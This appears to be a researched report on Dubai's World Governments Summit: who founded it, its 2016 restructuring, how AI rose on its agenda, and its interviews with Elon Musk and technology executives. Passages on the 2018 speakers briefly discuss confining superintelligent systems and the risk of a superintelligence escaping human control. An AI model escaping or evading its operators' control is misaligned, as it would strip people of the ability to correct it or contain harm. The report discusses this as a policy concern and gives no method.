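# Mohammad Al Gergawi and the World Governments Summit: Its Founding, Its Turn to AI and Its Record in AI Governance

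## How the summit was founded and who runs it

The World Governments Summit is a yearly conference in Dubai where heads of state, ministers, company executives and researchers discuss how governments work and how new technology may change them. The government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven emirates including Dubai, has run it since 2013. It began as the Government Summit, became the World Government Summit in 2016 and later changed "Government" to "Governments". Mohammad Al Gergawi, the UAE's Minister of Cabinet Affairs, has led it from the start.

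AI has since become one of the summit's main subjects. The discussions include AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that steer how people build and use AI, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks.

Two other officials appear alongside Al Gergawi throughout the summit's history: Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the ruler of Dubai and the UAE's Vice President and Prime Minister, and Omar Al Olama, the UAE's Minister of State for AI. Few accounts of the summit are independent, and most come from the organisers, Dubai government offices, or Emirati newspapers that reprint the state news agency, WAM.

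### Al Gergawi's posts

Al Gergawi became Minister of Cabinet Affairs in 2006. According to his official biography, the World Governments Summit's *His Excellency Mohammad Abdullah Al Gergawi*, he oversees the federal government's strategy and the performance of its departments. The biography also credits him with overseeing the launch of three programmes to improve how companies and government offices perform: the Dubai Quality Award (1994), an excellence programme for Dubai's own government (1997) and a similar federal award (2009). He also founded Dubai Holding, a large investment group, and chaired it until 2017.

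In February 2016, Sheikh Mohammed announced a reorganisation of the federal government on Twitter, using the summit's hashtag. Al Gergawi's Ministry of Cabinet Affairs became the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and The Future. The news site Emirates 24/7 reported that the ministry's new task was to prepare the country for a time after oil. Al Gergawi held the "future" portfolio until July 2020, with a mandate to develop a national strategy for foresight, the practice of planning for several possible futures.

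Sheikh Mohammed launched the Dubai Future Foundation that same spring, on 24 April 2016, as an independent research endowment, according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid adopts Dubai Future Agenda and launches Dubai Future Foundation* (2016). The Crown Prince of Dubai chairs its board. Al Gergawi is vice chairman and managing director and Al Olama is deputy managing director, under a decree described in Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid issues decree to restructure the Board of Trustees* (2025). Al Olama is also Al Gergawi's deputy at the summit.

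Al Gergawi's one post at the United Nations was on a 20-member panel on digital cooperation, to which Secretary-General António Guterres appointed him in 2018. Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, the chairman of the Chinese company Alibaba, led the panel. Guterres asked its members to find gaps in policy and research and to propose ways for countries to cooperate better on digital technology (United Nations, *Secretary-General Appoints High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, 2018). The mandate did not single out AI. Members served in a personal capacity, so Al Gergawi's seat gave the summit no standing at the UN.

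### The first Government Summit

Sheikh Mohammed announced the first summit as a meeting on public services, mainly for the UAE's own officials. The Dubai School of Government, now the Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government (MBRSG), joined as "knowledge partner". Al Gergawi was the school's founding president. The school expected more than 1,000 people from federal and local government, according to its *DSG Takes Part in the 1st Government Summit as a Knowledge Partner*. By 23 January 2013, Al Gergawi was speaking of 2,000 delegates and calling the event the largest gathering of governments in the Arab world, according to the World Governments Summit's *The government summit joins hands with local and global entities* (2013).

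The summit took place on 11 and 12 February 2013 under the theme "Leading Government Services". That December, Al Gergawi's ministry, the UAE Ministry of Cabinet Affairs, published a commemorative book, *The Government Summit 2013 Leading Government Services* (2013). It gives the organisers' own count of more than 3,000 attendees, with over 150 international experts and 30 sessions and workshops. The figure of 2,000 that still circulates is the forecast.

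Al Gergawi said he wanted better services, closer coordination between the federal government and the emirates, more skilled Emirati officials, and lessons from other countries. The partners suited those aims. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that compares their policies, helped to run a session on the quality of public services, and its deputy secretary-general sat on a panel about how to measure development. The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs wanted to make the winners of its Public Service Awards better known in the Arab world, and three workshops featured winners. Brazil's Getulio Vargas Foundation and Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy also joined.

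AI was not on the programme. The book describes each session and its speakers, and none of the titles or descriptions mention AI. It is also absent from the agenda that the organisers published five days before the opening, in the World Governments Summit's *The government summit in dubai to focus on innovative solutions* (2013). Officials from Canada and Australia explained how they offered many services at one counter, Danes described their move to electronic government, and a South Korean team presented its round-the-clock online services. The session closest to future technology was a workshop on foresight, where speakers from Britain, Australia and Singapore considered how service delivery might change. Sheikh Mohammed's own hope for technology was that citizens could handle all their dealings with government in one place, by mobile phone.

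### Who founded it

Judging from the documents, Sheikh Mohammed probably founded the summit and Al Gergawi organised it. The World Governments Summit's *Our Leadership* page credits Sheikh Mohammed with having "established" the summit in 2013. Al Gergawi's biography on the same site gives his title as "founding Chairman".

That title came later. He was Head of the Organizing Committee in the releases of January and February 2013 and the committee's chairman in the book of that December, a title he still used in February 2016. Until February 2016 there was no permanent organisation for him to chair. He was also not the public face of the first summit. Sheikh Mohammed and two deputy prime ministers held the three long dialogue sessions, and the book doesn't list Al Gergawi as a speaker at any session, though he appears in a photograph with the staff near the end.

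Frank Kane, editor-at-large of the business site AGBI, gave a different account in *Musk in Dubai?* (2025). He wrote that Al Gergawi launched the summit mainly to draw young Emiratis into the work of government, but he named no source. The 2013 programme only partly supports this. The aims included training UAE nationals, and one workshop dealt with youth, but most of the sessions were about services.

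Al Gergawi credited Sheikh Mohammed when he opened the 2016 summit, describing it as under the ruler's "patronage and direct supervision", according to the World Governments Summit's own report of the speech, *Al Gergawi* (2016). This is weak evidence about where the idea came from, since official announcements in the UAE habitually credit the country's rulers. Sheikh Mohammed's authority over the summit and Al Gergawi's running of it are well documented, but it remains unclear who first proposed it.

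### The restructuring of 2016

For three years the Government Summit was only an annual event. Shortly before the February 2016 summit, Al Gergawi announced ten changes to it. The WAM report, which Emirates 24/7 ran as *It's 'World Government Summit'*, attributes the decision to directives from Sheikh Mohammed. It describes the changes as made "this year" and the February summit as still to come, which suggests they date from the first weeks of 2016, though some online accounts put them in 2015.

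The first of the ten changes was a new name and logo, which Al Gergawi said reflected a wider international role and closer ties with bodies such as the UN, the World Bank and the OECD. The second, more important change was to turn the summit from a forum into an organisation that would work all year, publishing reports and development indicators and offering research and advice to more than 150 governments. Partners for the reports planned for 2016 included Deloitte, Oxford Analytica, Harvard University and The Economist, and one report was to deal with AI. The summit would also have an exhibition of government innovations, a guest country each year and an award for the best minister in the world. Smaller changes included different session lengths and formats, and a smartphone app that was part of two of the ten changes.

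In the opening address on 8 February, Al Gergawi argued that shaping the future took intense daily effort, so a yearly event was not enough. Four days later, the World Governments Summit's *His Highness Sheikh Mohammed Bin Rashid Al Maktoum Directs World Government Summit* (2016) announced that the summit had begun work as a year-round international organisation "with immediate effect", again on Sheikh Mohammed's instructions.

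Ten years later, the organisation does work year-round, though much of that work is more meetings. In June 2026 it announced a dialogue for Latin America and the Caribbean, set for that November under the patronage of the Dominican Republic's president, according to Emarat Al Youm's *القمة العالمية للحكومات تنظم "حوار أميركا اللاتينية والكاريبي 2026" في نوفمبر* (2026). In August it brought together seven candidates for UN Secretary-General, as reported in Al Bayan's *القمة العالمية للحكومات تجمع 7 مرشحين لمنصب أمين عام الأمم المتحدة* (2026).

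The summit also surveys ministers each year with the consulting firm PwC. Al Gergawi presented the 2026 results to ambassadors in September. Of the 61 ministers who responded, 79% expected their government's role to grow and 34% said their government had fully embraced change, according to Al Bayan's *القرقاوي* (2026). Lack of money was the obstacle ministers named most often, at 36%.

### Who runs it now

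Sheikh Mohammed remains the senior figure behind the summit, although the announcement of the 2027 edition also referred to the guidance of the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan. Al Gergawi is chairman, and the leadership page on the summit's website lists two ministers as vice-chairs, Al Olama and Ohood Al Roumi. Al Roumi, Minister of State for Government Development and the Future, spoke at the first summit in 2013 as head of the Prime Minister's Office.

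That office is part of Al Gergawi's ministry and has been close to the summit for years. The World Economic Forum's older profile, *Omar Sultan Al Olama*, places the summit in the Prime Minister's Office and lists Al Olama as the summit's managing director. A newer World Economic Forum profile adds that he became director general of the office in 2023. Mohamed Al Sharhan now runs the summit organisation day to day as its director, below the three ministers.

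Foreign delegations come through diplomatic channels. In November 2026 the UAE's Foreign Ministry and the summit organisation briefed more than 100 ambassadors and diplomats on how to nominate and register participants for the next edition, the deadlines, and whom to contact, according to Al Bayan's *أكثر من 100 سفير ودبلوماسي يشاركون في اللقاء التنسيقي* (2026). At a separate partners' meeting in September 2026, Al Olama told more than 100 chief executives and other leaders from partner firms, research contributors and media groups that partners were an extension of the summit's role, according to Al Bayan's *القمة العالمية للحكومات ترسخ شراكاتها الاستراتيجية* (2026).

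The partners and members on the summit's site include the World Bank, the World Health Organization and the World Economic Forum, as well as Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which all have large AI businesses. The organisation's description of itself, World Governments Summit's *Organization*, lists sessions, attendees and "media resources", but no budget or source of funds. The best clue to the funding is the UAE Ministry of Finance's *World Government Summit 2024* (2025), in which the minister of state for financial affairs called his ministry a "strategic partner" of the event but did not mention a sum. Public money probably covers a good part of the cost, since the state hosts the summit, but the split between the state and the companies is unknown.

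The summit is in practice an arm of the UAE government with outside partners, although online reference works class it as a non-governmental organisation. The government hosts the event, the prime minister ordered its restructuring, three serving ministers lead it, and the Foreign Ministry helps to manage its guest list. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs holds the copyright in the 2013 book. A policy launched at the summit is therefore not independent of the government. The organisation calls itself "global, neutral, non-profit", but that is not the same as being non-governmental, since many state bodies are non-profit. Its legal form is less clear, because the Arabic reports call it a *mu'assasa*, which can mean a foundation or simply an institution.

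### How large it has become

Attendance has roughly doubled since 2013, by the organisers' and the government's counts. Dubai Protocol reported about 4,000 participants for 2015, and its *World Government Summit opens in Dubai* (2019) gives a similar number for 2019. The World Governments Summit's *More than 30 heads of state to gather in Dubai* (2025) gives the forecast for 2025, and Dubai Media Office's *Guided by the vision of UAE President and Mohammed bin Rashid* gives the total for 2026.

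| Year | Participants | Countries or governments | When the figure appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | over 3,000 | mainly the UAE and other Arab countries | after the event |
| 2015 | about 4,000 | the UAE and 93 others | during the event |
| 2016 | over 4,500 | over 130 | after the event |
| 2019 | over 4,000 | 140 | opening day |
| 2025 | over 6,000 | 140 delegations | two weeks before |
| 2026 | over 6,250 | over 150 | after the event |

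These attendance figures are not very reliable. For 2016 the organisers gave "over 3,000" people from 125 countries on the first day and over 4,500 from more than 130 countries at the close. The 2025 forecast came with the remark that attendance had risen by more than half in a year, which would put 2024 at about 4,000, no higher than 2015. On these figures, most of the growth is recent. Kane, who attended in 2025, confirms that the summit was crowded. He heard a semi-official figure of about 6,000 for the first day, thought it felt like far more, and could not get into the hall for Al Gergawi's opening address.

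The programme has grown much faster than the audience, from 30 sessions in 2013 to more than 445 in 2026. The number of leaders is harder to compare because the organisers expected over 30 heads of state and government in 2025, while the total of over 60 for 2026 includes their deputies. The next edition will run from 1 to 3 February 2027.

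## How AI moved to the centre of the agenda

AI's prominence on the summit's agenda has risen unevenly. The organisers first listed it as a topic in 2015 and gave it its own series of talks in 2018. It then lost ground to other subjects until OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By 2026, Al Gergawi was putting AI first among the forces changing humanity, and some press reports said the summit had shifted its focus to AI.

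### From public services to AI, 2014–2017

The second summit, in February 2014, had the same theme as the first, "Leading Government Services". Al Gergawi wanted governments to learn from how airlines, hotels and banks treat their customers, according to the World Governments Summit's *Agenda for second government summit unveiled* (2014). The agenda covered technology mainly as "smart" public services and smart education, and the announcement does not mention AI.

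AI appeared on the agenda a year later. PR Newswire's release for the opening day of the 2015 summit, *International Government and Business Leaders Convene for Summit on 'Shaping Future Governments'*, lists "using artificial intelligence to meet public needs" among the topics of more than 50 sessions, along with big data, smart cities and government services by mobile phone.

The plans for 2016 went further, with The Economist to be the partner for the summit's report on AI, according to Emirates 24/7's *It's 'World Government Summit': 150 governments in Dubai from Feb. 8-10*. The Museum of the Future, a Dubai project that had held its first exhibition at the 2015 summit, was to focus on robotics and AI. In his opening address in 2016, Al Gergawi said that governments needed to shape the future and not wait for it to arrive "with its challenges", and that the purpose of every government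 should be human happiness, according to the World Governments Summit's *HE Al Gergawi opens 2016 world government summit* (2016).

Happiness was a more prominent theme than AI at the next edition, in 2017. The organisers counted 114 sessions. In the World Governments Summit's *Agenda 2017* (2017), 18 session titles contain the word "happiness" or "happy", and none mentions AI. The sessions closest to the subject were a talk on staying happy in the age of robots, another on self-driving transport, and a panel that included a journalist who covered AI. Al Gergawi devoted most of his opening speech to populism, protectionism and the future of globalisation. He warned that "scientific revolutions" would threaten millions of jobs, but the long extracts in Khaleej Times (2017) do not name AI as one of those revolutions.

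### The AI minister and the 2018 summit

Sheikh Mohammed made AI a national priority in October 2017, four months before the next summit. When he launched the country's AI strategy, he called AI "the new wave after the Smart Government", according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2017). He presented AI as a new stage of work that had begun with electronic services 16 years earlier, and so as a continuation of the effort to improve public services, the subject of the first summit.

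A few days later he appointed Omar Al Olama as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, the world's first such minister. Al Olama was 27 and already helped run the summit.

The effect on the programme was immediate. The World Governments Summit's *Shaping Future Governments* (2018) lists a track on AI and its impact on governments, with seven talks over two days. The first was a beginner's introduction, "A.I. 101". Later talks covered cities, jobs, morality, the case for public investment in AI and robotics, and whether anyone could govern AI. An all-day workshop on AI governance took place the day before the summit opened. The National's *Governments must control the rise of artificial intelligence, experts say* called the difficulty of regulating such fast-moving technology a key theme of the summit. AI still shared the programme with gene editing, cryptocurrencies, happiness and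 settlements in space.

Al Gergawi made his most dramatic forecasts in his 2018 opening speech. He said that AI would eliminate 74% of jobs and that by 2045 people would be able to upload the contents of a human mind to a data centre, according to Saleh and McGinley's report for the business news site Zawya. He gave no date for the job losses, so that forecast is hard to check. He also called data the "oil of the future" and said that companies such as Google and Facebook would soon know more about people than governments did, according to Arab News' *Data is ‘oil of the future,’ Dubai government summit told* (2018).

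He advised that governments "must be prepared" and left the details to the summit's discussions. Al Olama had said soon after his appointment that he would draft legislation on how government bodies use technology.

### The plan for global AI protocols

Al Gergawi made his most direct proposal on AI governance at a different event, the first annual meeting of the World Economic Forum's Global Future Councils, held in Dubai in November 2016. The councils are groups of experts from universities, companies, governments and civil society who advise on long-term issues. Al Gergawi co-chaired the meeting, which had more than 700 participants, according to the World Economic Forum's *UAE Minister Gergawi* (2016).

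A year later, he opened the second meeting by declaring the UAE an "open global laboratory" for new technology, according to the World Economic Forum's *UAE to Become Open Global Laboratory to Fashion the Future* (2017). When the meeting closed on 12 November 2017, he announced that the UAE would work with the Forum on global protocols for AI and the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", the Forum's name for the current wave of new technologies. The country would also set up a Centre for Future Readiness, create a framework for assessing countries' readiness, and appoint "future ambassadors".

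The announcement, in the World Economic Forum's *Annual Meeting of the Global Future Councils Ends with Pledge* (2017), does not specify what the protocols would contain, who would adopt them or whether they would be binding. Other participants were more specific about the dangers, mentioning AI weapons and threats to privacy. They proposed regulations that would set minimum safeguards and change quickly as technology advanced. The Forum's council on AI and robotics also agreed to advise the new AI ministry informally.

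It is unclear what became of the protocols. Published accounts of Al Gergawi's later opening speeches do not mention them, which suggests that the plan lapsed or became part of other work.

### Other subjects take over, 2019–2022

In 2019 Al Gergawi said the world was moving from an age of innovation to an "Age of Imagination", according to MENA Herald's *Governments are Shifting from the Age of Innovation* (2019). He also argued that private companies, which were investing more and more in research, now had more influence over the future than governments "in their old form", according to Arab News' *UAE’s Minister of Future* (2019).

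The public programme in 2019 had less on AI than the year before. Only two talks in the main halls on 10 and 11 February had AI in their titles, one about wellbeing and the other about intellectual property (World Governments Summit, 2019). Most of the AI work took place in invitation-only meetings, including the Global Governance of AI Roundtable.

There was no summit in 2020 or 2021. Three weeks before the March 2022 summit, Al Gergawi named its 15 forums, none of which was about AI. The new technology forums covered cryptocurrencies and the metaverse, a proposed virtual world in which people would work, trade and meet. He mentioned the AI minister only in passing, while talking about cybersecurity, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *World Government Summit hailed "Summit of the next Decade"* (2022).

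### After ChatGPT

Al Gergawi returned to AI in his opening speech on 13 February 2023, less than three months after the release of ChatGPT. He said five transformations would change the world: climate change, new economic blocs, population growth, a new meaning of illiteracy, and AI. He predicted that the illiterate of the future would be people who could not work with AI.

This was also his strongest appeal for adoption. He said that AI would determine the power of governments and that using it was "no longer an option", meaning that governments had no choice. He argued that many had already lost the public's trust to companies because they were slow to adopt new technology, and that those that held back would end up isolated, as if in ancient times. He put the average AI readiness of the world's governments at under 50%, but the World Governments Summit's *Governments must be proactive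 in adopting technologies* (2023) gives no source for that figure.

By 2024 AI had become a selling point. Three weeks before the opening, The National published *Dubai’s World Government Summit to explore future of AI* (2024), and one of the themes in the summit's programme was "Generative AI and the Next Frontiers" (World Governments Summit, 2024). Generative AI produces text, images and other content, as ChatGPT does.

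Al Gergawi built that year's speech around four figures, on the cost of violence, Asia's share of economic growth, AI, and the decline of globalisation. He said AI's ability to learn had increased a thousandfold in a single year, but did not explain how this was measured. *Wgs 2024 Calls For Tech Collaboration To Tackle Challenges, Seize Opportunities* (Saleh, 2024) reports that he also cited projections that AI could automate up to 70% of tasks in various sectors. This was a milder claim than his 2018 forecast about jobs, since a job usually consists of many tasks and can remain when some are automated. For the first time, he dwelt on a misuse of AI, calling the technology a "double-edged sword" and false information one of the biggest challenges facing humanity, according to *Mandate of WGS is to focus on opportunities, vast space for progress* (Emirates 24/7, 2024).

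Economy Middle East (2025) reported that, before the 2025 summit, Al Gergawi looked forward to hearing technology leaders from China and the United States. The organisers promoted a gathering of 100 AI experts, held with Time magazine, as a major highlight. But none of the six official themes had AI in its name, according to The Siasat Daily's *World Governments Summit 2025 kicks off in Dubai* (2025).

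In the opening speech, Al Gergawi predicted that AI would advance civilisation faster over the next 25 years than at any time in history. He ended with an appeal to "our humanitarian values", which in Webster's account in *World Governments Summit* is about poverty, though the phrase can look like a call for ethical AI. Al Gergawi said that ending hunger and disease would cost about $800 billion a year, and that the 50 largest economies could more than cover this with 1% of their GDP.

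### The 2026 summit

Middle East Online's *Leaders gather in Dubai as World Governments Summit shifts focus to AI* (2026) describes the summit's first day as a move from abstract debate to "sovereign AI governance". But most of its examples are of governments using AI in urban planning, education and healthcare, and it mentions no new rule or agreement. Euronews' *World Government Summit 2026 sets ambitious agenda to shape the future* (2026) is more restrained and places AI alongside climate and economic risks.

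The 2026 programme only partly supports the idea of a shift. AI had its own forum on the first day, according to Khaleej Times' *World Governments Summit 2026 to begin February 3–5 with record participation*, but it was one of 25, and AI was again missing from the names of the official themes. None of the 30 sessions in 2013 was about AI, and in 2018 there were seven talks on it. It is unclear how many of the more than 445 sessions in 2026 dealt with AI. The number is probably much higher, but the whole programme has grown too.

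AI was more prominent in Al Gergawi's opening speech on 3 February. He named AI, advanced medicine, brain science and digital environments as four forces changing humanity. He called AI "a partner in the thinking process" and said it would soon be able to make all medical diagnoses without a doctor, according to Khaleej Times' *'New kind of humanity': UAE minister urges governments to rethink roles* (2026). He expected AI's computing power to grow 800,000 to a million times in ten years, or almost fourfold each year.

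Al Gergawi also thought the partnership might not last. He said AI could become a "contributing intelligence" and then a "decisive intelligence", according to Arab News' *Governments must recognize their ultimate responsibility to serve people says WGS chairman* (2026). He probably meant AI that makes decisions itself, since he also spoke of a new layer of decision-making.

In *Rise of AI is redefining human capabilities, Mohammed Al Gergawi says*, Dennehy reports that Al Gergawi answered people who feared such changes by recalling that Socrates had believed writing weakened memory. He said the future belonged to people who had "audacity and courage" and could adapt. But writing never made decisions for anyone, so its history is a poor guide to what the "decisive intelligence" he forecast might do.

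### What Al Gergawi asks of governments

Al Gergawi's advice to governments has changed little in ten years. He asks them to prepare early, adopt new technology and use it to serve people. In 2016 he warned that unprepared governments would waste the wealth and time of future generations, and in 2026 he said that "history forgets those who wait". The 2026 speech also had a new emphasis. Gokulan's *AI won’t just change jobs* reports that he wanted governments to replace bureaucracy with institutions designed around people, and that he said the real danger was falling behind humanity, not technology. His main example was Generation Z, which he expected to make up 40% of the world's workforce by 2040 and to want instant services and continuous learning.

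Over the years, Al Gergawi has raised the risks of lost jobs, missing skills, companies that know too much about people, and false information. No published account of his opening speeches shows him discussing the possibility of people losing control of an AI system, or asking for binding rules on AI developers. He came closest to asking for such rules with the 2017 protocols, and in 2024 he called in general terms for countries to work together to reduce the risks of technology.

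This silence may be weak evidence of his private views. Opening addresses are short, newspapers and the state news agency usually summarise them, and AI policy is Al Olama's job. But the addresses are his main public statements at the summit each year, and in them he treats AI mainly as something governments must keep up with.

### Why the agenda changed

National policy probably explains the first rise of AI on the agenda, and worldwide interest the second. The AI track appeared four months after the government launched its strategy and created the ministry. The UAE government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031* aims to make the country one of the leading nations in AI by 2031 and to generate up to 335 billion dirhams (about $91 billion) in extra growth. It refers to an announcement the UAE made at the February 2018 summit, so the government was using the event to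 promote its AI plans. The strategy's line that the UAE will "build an AI economy, not wait for one" closely resembles Al Gergawi's 2016 remarks about the future.

The strategy does not fully explain AI's place on the summit's agenda. AI was already a topic there in 2015, and it had no forum in 2022 even though the strategy and the minister were still in place.

Al Gergawi's "future" portfolio of 2016–2020 is a weaker explanation. It fits the summit's wide interest in new technology during those years, from gene editing to space settlements. But AI was on the agenda before he took the portfolio, and it became most prominent after he gave it up.

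The return of AI in 2023 fits worldwide interest much better than it fits UAE policy. Little had changed in the country's AI policy between March 2022, when Al Gergawi presented forums on cryptocurrencies and the metaverse, and February 2023, when he told governments that they had to adopt AI. The big change in that period was the arrival of ChatGPT. The 2022 forums also fit worldwide interest, since cryptocurrencies and the metaverse had attracted enormous attention from investors and the press the year before.

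## The technology leaders and AI researchers who spoke there

Al Gergawi's best-known interviews at the summit were with Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, in 2017 and 2023. Omar Al Olama has conducted most of the other prominent interviews about AI, including those with the heads of OpenAI, Google and the chip maker Nvidia.

### Al Gergawi's first interview with Musk

Musk appeared in person on 13 February 2017, before an audience that included the Crown Prince of Dubai, according to Dubai Protocol's *Al Gergawi interviews Elon Musk about artificial intelligence* (2017). Al Gergawi introduced Musk by comparing him to Albert Einstein. NZ Herald noted that Musk was in Dubai to launch Tesla in the Middle East.

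According to Patel in *Elon Musk Wonders If Maybe Aliens Already Live Among Us*, Al Gergawi told Musk that some people thought AI would end humanity and others thought it would benefit humanity, and asked him, "Which one is it?" Musk answered that it was both. He compared digital superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to a visit from super-intelligent aliens expected within 10 or 20 years.

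Musk said the danger was AGI much smarter than the smartest human. He was not worried about "narrow" AI, such as the software that drives a car. He thought people might keep control of AGI by merging with it through a fast connection between the brain and computers.

Al Gergawi also asked Musk what advice he had for the 139 governments at the summit. Musk's first suggestion was to pay close attention to AI, according to World Governments Summit's *Elon Musk* (2018). He said scientists could get so absorbed in their work that they missed its consequences, so governments should "keep a close eye" on AI to protect public safety. Newsweek presented this as a call for regulation, but the remarks it quotes don't include one, and Musk named no law, agency or safety test. He also advised governments to plan for electric vehicles and rising demand for electricity, according to World Government Summit's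 *Elon Musk warns global governments about the future* (2017). This advice also suited Tesla's business, as the company had just started taking orders for electric cars in the UAE.

Musk was more specific about jobs. He thought driving of all kinds might employ more people than any other work, and that self-driving vehicles could leave 12% to 15% of the workforce unemployed over 20 years. He said governments would then have no choice but to introduce a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. BIEN, an international network that promotes discussion of basic income, stressed that Musk was predicting this rather than wishing for it. Musk thought it would be much harder to give people a sense of purpose without work.

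Musk also predicted that within about ten years it would be very unusual for carmakers to build cars that were not fully autonomous. That period ends in February 2027, and the prediction will almost certainly be wrong, since most new cars still need a driver.

Al Gergawi doesn't seem to have pressed Musk on what governments should do about AI. Press reports mention follow-up questions about aliens and Musk's wish to die on Mars, but none about how a government could monitor research inside private companies. The reports quote only parts of the conversation, which lasted more than 38 minutes, so he may have asked.

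### The second interview

The two men spoke again on 15 February 2023, this time with Musk on a video link. The programme scheduled "A Conversation with Elon Musk 2.0" for 37 minutes in the main hall, according to World Governments Summit's *A Conversation with Elon Musk 2.0* (2023). Musk had bought Twitter a few months earlier, and many of Al Gergawi's questions were about it. He asked why Musk had not built his own platform, where Twitter would be in five years, and how governments could best use it to serve their citizens, according to Arab News' *Government officials warned over having ‘too much of a world’* (2023). Musk advised ministers to write their own tweets and sound like themselves. Al Gergawi also asked about disinformation, according to The National, and about the unidentified objects the United States had just shot down.

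When Al Gergawi asked Musk how technology would develop over the next ten years, Musk called AI one of the biggest risks to the future of civilisation, as reported in Telangana Today's *AI one of biggest risks to civilisation, warns Elon Musk* (2023). Musk said ChatGPT had shown the public how advanced AI already was, and that much more advanced versions were on the way.

This time Musk clearly asked for regulation. He pointed out that public bodies oversee the safety of aircraft, cars and medicines, and said AI was a bigger risk than any of them. Modern Diplomacy's *Dubai Summit* (2023) quotes him as saying that oversight might slow AI down a little, but "that could be a good thing". He wanted governments to act "ASAP" because a slow reaction to an AI failure could threaten civilisation, according to Gulf News' *At WGS Dubai, Elon Musk confirms potential timeline for new CEO* (2023).

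Musk's proposal was only an outline. His comparison with aircraft and medicines suggests that AI developers should need approval before they release a system, because regulators usually approve those products before anyone may sell them. In the published remarks, Musk did not say this or specify which systems a regulator should cover.

In the same conversation, Musk warned the World Government Summit against "too much of a single world government". He argued that separate civilisations protect humanity because one can survive when another fails. He said that while Rome was falling, the Islamic world was rising and preserved much Roman knowledge. He later joked on Twitter that the summit had "seemed like the right venue" for this message, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk says 'single world government' could lead to end of civilization* (2023).

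Musk's warning is hard to reconcile with his fears about AI. Each country could set up its own regulator without a world government, but a national regulator cannot stop a developer from building a dangerous system in another country. If AI threatens civilisation, as Musk said, governments probably need to cooperate more closely than he wanted. None of the reports shows Al Gergawi raising this problem or asking who should regulate AI, and the question they record about what governments should do was about Twitter.

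### The researchers of 2018

The 2018 summit introduced a series of talks on AI and included speakers who study the technology's dangers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, spoke on "Future Cities & AI". He said AI could make cities safer and more responsive but warned against overconfidence in models and objectives, and against "progressive enfeeblement", according to TradeArabia's *AI’s opportunities, limitations in focus at summit* (2018).

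Russell warned that people are the most important part of a city and may not behave as a computer model predicts. He said designers must allow for "massive uncertainty" about what people want. For example, a system with the fixed goal of keeping traffic moving might do so at the expense of pedestrians if its goal didn't include them. In his research, Russell proposes machines that treat human wishes as uncertain, and so defer to people and let them switch the machines off. Enfeeblement is a slower danger, in which people hand over so many tasks that they lose the ability to run things themselves.

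Roman Yampolskiy, who researches AI safety and cybersecurity, gave a talk called "The AI Security Paradox". He described steps governments should take towards confining superintelligent systems so that they can affect the outside world only through channels their operators control. He also warned that computer-controlled robots would make security threats harder to predict, and that without proper risk assessment AI could endanger defences, economies and social structures.

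Kevin Kelly, a technology writer who co-founded the magazine Wired, took the opposite view in his introductory talk, "A.I. 101". He said that governments should be slow to regulate AI and should welcome the new jobs it would create. He also told the audience, "You are not late," and encouraged governments to start their own projects.

Kelly's advice is sound mainly when people can correct mistakes after they happen. With most technologies, governments can wait to see what goes wrong and then write rules. That is reasonable for an AI tool that helps a city plan its bus routes, but much riskier for the systems that concerned Yampolskiy, because people might not get a second chance to contain a superintelligence that escaped their control.

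### Executives and "sovereign" AI

From 2024 the heads of large technology companies dominated the summit's best-publicised AI sessions. Al Olama conducted nearly all of the interviews.

| Date | Speaker | Interviewer or moderator | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February 2024 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Al Olama | on stage |
| 13 February 2024 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Al Olama | by video |
| 11 February 2025 | Robin Li, Baidu | Al Olama | on stage |
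| 12 February 2025 | Sundar Pichai, Google | Al Olama | by video |
| 12 February 2025 | Larry Ellison, Oracle | Tony Blair, former British prime minister | by video |
| 13 February 2025 | Elon Musk | Al Olama | by video |
| 4 February 2026 | Joseph Tsai, Alibaba, and Chamath Palihapitiya, Social Capital | Al Olama | joint session |

The most common advice in these sessions was that countries should own their AI. Huang told governments to build "sovereign" AI systems trained on their own language, culture and data, and not to let anyone else do it for them. He said they should start with infrastructure rather than a particular application, just as a country that wants energy must first build generators (World Governments Summit, *Omar Al Olama interviews founder of NVIDIA*, 2024). He saw no reason to fear AI. Like Musk, he compared regulating AI to regulating cars and medicines, but he drew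 a milder conclusion. He said each industry already has safety rules, and AI would reach the public through those industries.

Nvidia sells the chips that such infrastructure needs. The Circuit's *Jensen Huang* (2024) called Huang's appearance "a strong sales pitch". On the same day, according to NVIDIA, a subsidiary of Dubai's electricity and water authority announced it would build a data centre with the company. Huang also said that building national AI was "not that costly". This may be true of a modest system in a country's own language, but not of the most advanced AI. At the 2026 summit, Tsai said the largest cloud computing companies were each investing $120 billion to $150 billion a year.

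Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, argued instead that governments lacked unified data, which he calls the "missing link" in Bloomberg Law's *Oracle’s Ellison Calls for Governments to Unify Data to Feed AI* (2025). He wanted each country to combine its records on health, farming, infrastructure, procurement and borders in one secure database that AI models could use. The World Governments Summit's own account, *Oracle CTO* (2025), adds that the data should sit in "sovereign data centres". Oracle's main business is databases, and it also runs data centres. A single database could help a government spot fraud or plan hospitals, but it would also give officials a very detailed picture of each citizen and give hackers one target instead of many.

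Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, and Palihapitiya, an American investor, argued in 2026 that countries could gain independence through open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Palihapitiya said that within three to five years every country would face a decision about the "sovereignty of their own productivity". Tsai said governments liked open-source AI because it let them keep control of their data. He said Alibaba gives away its Qwen models and profits when customers pay to train and run models on its cloud service (World Governments Summit, 2026).

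Huang, Ellison and Tsai each recommended a form of independence that their own company could supply. A country that took all their advice would hold its own data and run its own models, but it would probably still depend on foreign companies for chips, software and technical help. Their advice may still be right, since relying on a single foreign AI service is risky. But governments would need advice from people with no financial interest in these products before judging how much to buy.

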